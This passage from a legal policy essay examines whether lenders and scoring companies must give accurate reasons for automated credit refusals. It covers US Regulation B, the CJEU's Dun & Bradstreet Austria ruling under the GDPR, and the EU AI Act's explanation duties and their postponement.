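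The duty itself has survived because the circulars interpreted Regulation B and imposed no legal requirements of their own. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, still requires reasons to accurately describe the factors a lender actually considered, and it contains no exception for complex models. The CFPB amended the regulation in 2026, but the summary of its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* lists changes on other subjects, such as practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally.

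Without the circular, lenders no longer have a clear statement that they must validate their explanations. The bank could now more easily argue that 95% agreement between its imitation model and the real one was good enough. I think that argument should fail, because a false reason is inaccurate whatever method produced it, but a court would have to reach that conclusion without relying on the circular.

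### Who can act against the bank

Several federal agencies enforce Regulation B, depending on the type of lender. The CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities* lists the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the CFPB itself among them, and makes the Federal Trade Commission responsible for most lenders that no other agency covers. Agencies can also refer cases to the Attorney General.

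The applicant can sue without waiting for any of them. She has five years to sue for her actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and her legal costs. Applicants can also sue as a group, but their total punitive damages are then limited to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. If a bank worth $1 billion sent false letters to 50,000 people, each could get at most $10 in punitive damages. They could also claim their actual losses, although an applicant whom the bank would have refused anyway may struggle to show that the wrong reason cost her anything.

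The bank might plead inadvertent error, which excuses mistakes in notices caused by, for example, a clerical slip or a computer malfunction. That defence fits poorly here, because the bank's engineers chose the imitation model deliberately. Even if the defence applied, the bank would have to correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it.

Public enforcement has weakened considerably. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the CFPB's 2025 and 2026 changes in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 2026). It found that the agency had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The agency had started one new case under its new priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 a year historically, and its staff had fallen by almost 40%. These figures cover all of the agency's work, so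 it's unclear how many of the dropped cases concerned refusal notices. But examiners are best placed to compare a bank's letters with its model, and fewer of them are now doing so.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. A company may still make them in some circumstances, such as when the person consents, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them, on request, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

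In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), decided what that phrase means. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had found her not creditworthy.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain. The company appealed, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It gave CK no further information, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK went back to court, and the Viennese judges asked the CJEU exactly what the company had to tell her.

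They had reason to doubt what the company had already told her. It said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. But she had been refused the contract because of an assessment that reached the opposite conclusion.

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The company can't avoid this duty by citing its system's complexity, and it must explain how the real assessment came out so differently from the score it sent her.

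An explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The right to an explanation exists so that people can contest decisions, and a list of parameters would not help them do that. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For a loan applicant, that could be a sentence stating that she would have received the loan if her income had been 5,000 higher. This kind of explanation is among the easiest for an auditor to verify.

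Under the CJEU's ruling, a company can't decide on its own to withhold trade secrets from the person affected. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much that person may see. The same procedure applies to information about other people. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. By contrast, ITI's principles would let a company withhold "sensitive IP" without a neutral party examining the claim.

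The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. An earlier ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA loosens that limit. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. So if a supplier calculated the applicant's 31% and the bank followed it almost automatically, the supplier could owe her an explanation. But if a loan officer considered the 31% alongside other evidence and made an independent decision, the applicant might have no right to one under Article 15(1)(h).

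### Two duties in the AI Act

The AI Act partly fills this gap. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR applies first to fully automated refusals.

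Since credit assessment is a high-risk use, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation. The bank would have to do more than tell her it used AI, but "main elements" is vaguer than Regulation B's "principal reasons". The bank might argue that the main elements were the estimate and the cut-off, and leave out her income. That would be a poor reading, since she could hardly contest a decision without knowing what it was based on.

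Article 13 applies earlier in the supply chain and requires developers to make the output of high-risk systems interpretable for deployers. Developers must also supply instructions that describe details such as the system's accuracy, its limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. Under Article 13, the developer owes this to the bank and not to the applicant, but a bank that buys its model needs such information to answer her. ITI wanted explanation duties to begin only after deployment, whereas Article 13 makes the developer consider them while designing the system.

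The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them would have started to apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names credit assessment among the affected uses. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the bank's, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by sectoral EU laws. The stated purpose of the delay was to have the necessary standards and support ready first.

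It is less clear when the applicant can use Article 86. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the postponement of the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Article 13. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it might formally apply already. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a bank that received a request in December 2026 could argue that it doesn't yet have a high-risk system.

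### The laws and the voluntary texts

The table compares the laws with three voluntary texts on the four conditions of enforceability.

| Text | Who owes the duty | What would breach it | Who can get the evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The lender | Giving no reason, a vague one or a false one | Regulators, and courts if someone sues | Damages, legal costs, action by an agency |
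| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the automated decision, including some scoring companies | Refusing to explain, or not explaining what actually happened | Data protection authorities and courts, even if the company claims secrecy | Compensation, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer | Selling a system whose output deployers can't interpret | National authorities, once it applies | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
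| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Refusing a clear explanation of the decision | National authorities | Depends largely on national law |
| ACM's 2022 statement | Managers, who are only "encouraged" | Nothing | Nobody, unless the company agrees | None |
| Partnership on AI, seventh tenet | Members | Nothing definite | Nobody | None that the Partnership publicises |
| IEEE 7001 | Whoever claims to comply | Lacking a feature the claimed level requires | An assessor whom the company lets in | None, unless a contract or law adds one |

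The legal duties are not much more precise than the Partnership's tenet about how to explain a decision. Regulation B doesn't prescribe a single way to select reasons, and the CJEU left the Viennese court to decide what would be intelligible to CK. But a court can settle a dispute over "principal reasons" or "meaningful information", and later applicants can rely on its answer. Nobody has that power over the word "understandable" in the Partnership's tenet, so it can remain as vague as it was in 2016.

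Even so, a legal duty to explain can take years to enforce. CK won a final ruling in October 2019, but more than five years later the CJEU was still clarifying what the company had to tell her, before sending the case back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract that far. Regulation B is better designed in this respect because the lender must send the reasons, or offer to provide them, without waiting for a request.

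### Were those the real reasons?

CK could see that something was wrong because a very good score didn't fit with a refusal. The applicant would find no such clue in a letter that gives her short credit history as the reason, because her history really is short. Both legal systems give her the right to a true reason, but she can't exercise her right to challenge a false one if she never suspects that it's false.

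The Viennese court had appointed an expert to work out what CK would need to check the company's account. He wanted her to receive the data about her, the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced the same value. He also proposed a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

Such a list could expose a false claim of equal weighting. Suppose a score is a weighted average of two factors. One person has 80 points for the first and 40 for the second, while another has 40 and 80. With equal weights, both would score 60. If their actual scores are 72 and 48, the company must have given the first factor a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, since 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72 and 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 80 = 48.

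The CJEU did not give CK a general right to all of this. It required the company to explain the procedure it actually used, and left the authority or court to decide whether to disclose disputed trade secrets and other people's data. An official might be able to run the test, but someone has to ask for it and pay an expert who understands the model. Even a complete list of a neural network's scores might not show how it produced them.

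An American applicant who sues can ask the court to order the bank to produce its records, but they may be gone. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep application files for 25 months, although she has five years to sue. The file might also not include the version of the model that refused her. None of the four legal provisions in the table expressly requires the bank to test a sample of its letters against the model. Such testing would catch many false reasons before anyone had to go to court.

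A language model that assessed applications would be even harder to explain, because no auditor can yet establish everything that influenced its output. The law could leave that risk with the bank. Under the reasoning in the CFPB's 2022 circular, a lender that can't validate its reasons isn't allowed to use the model. This stops the bank from profiting from the technical problem, although it doesn't solve it. It could also deny borrowers a more accurate model, which would harm anyone whom that model would have approved but a simpler one refuses.

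### Do legal duties just produce form letters?

One objection to a legal duty to explain is that it produces paperwork instead of understanding. American credit refusal notices illustrate this. Lenders can satisfy the duty to state reasons by properly using the CFPB's sample forms, so a cautious lender has good reason to copy them. An applicant who reads "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" doesn't learn how much more she needs, and a lender can send the same line to thousands of people. In 2023 the CFPB warned lenders against using its checklist when the listed reasons were wrong, which suggests it thought they might be tempted to.

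More detailed rules could make this worse. If the law demanded a full technical account, lenders would probably send several pages that few applicants could follow. The CJEU avoided that by requiring concise explanations, but these can easily become stock phrases.

A few accurate words can help an applicant correct a mistake, though the objection is right that such a notice teaches her little. Suppose she earns $42,000 and a clerk typed $24,000. If the letter gives "income" as the reason, she can ask which figure the bank used, whereas a letter saying only that she did not meet the bank's criteria would give her no reason to suspect a mistake. According to passages quoted in the Federal Register, the Senate committee behind the 1976 law expected that applicants could correct decisions based on "misinformation or inadequate information". American courts have also reasoned that lenders who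 know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate.

CK's case supports the same reply. The company's explanation was short and apparently false, but it gave a score and a method that she and the court could compare with what had happened. Catching the company would have been harder if it had told her nothing.

A bank could also make short notices more useful by adding one line that states the income at which it would have approved the same application.
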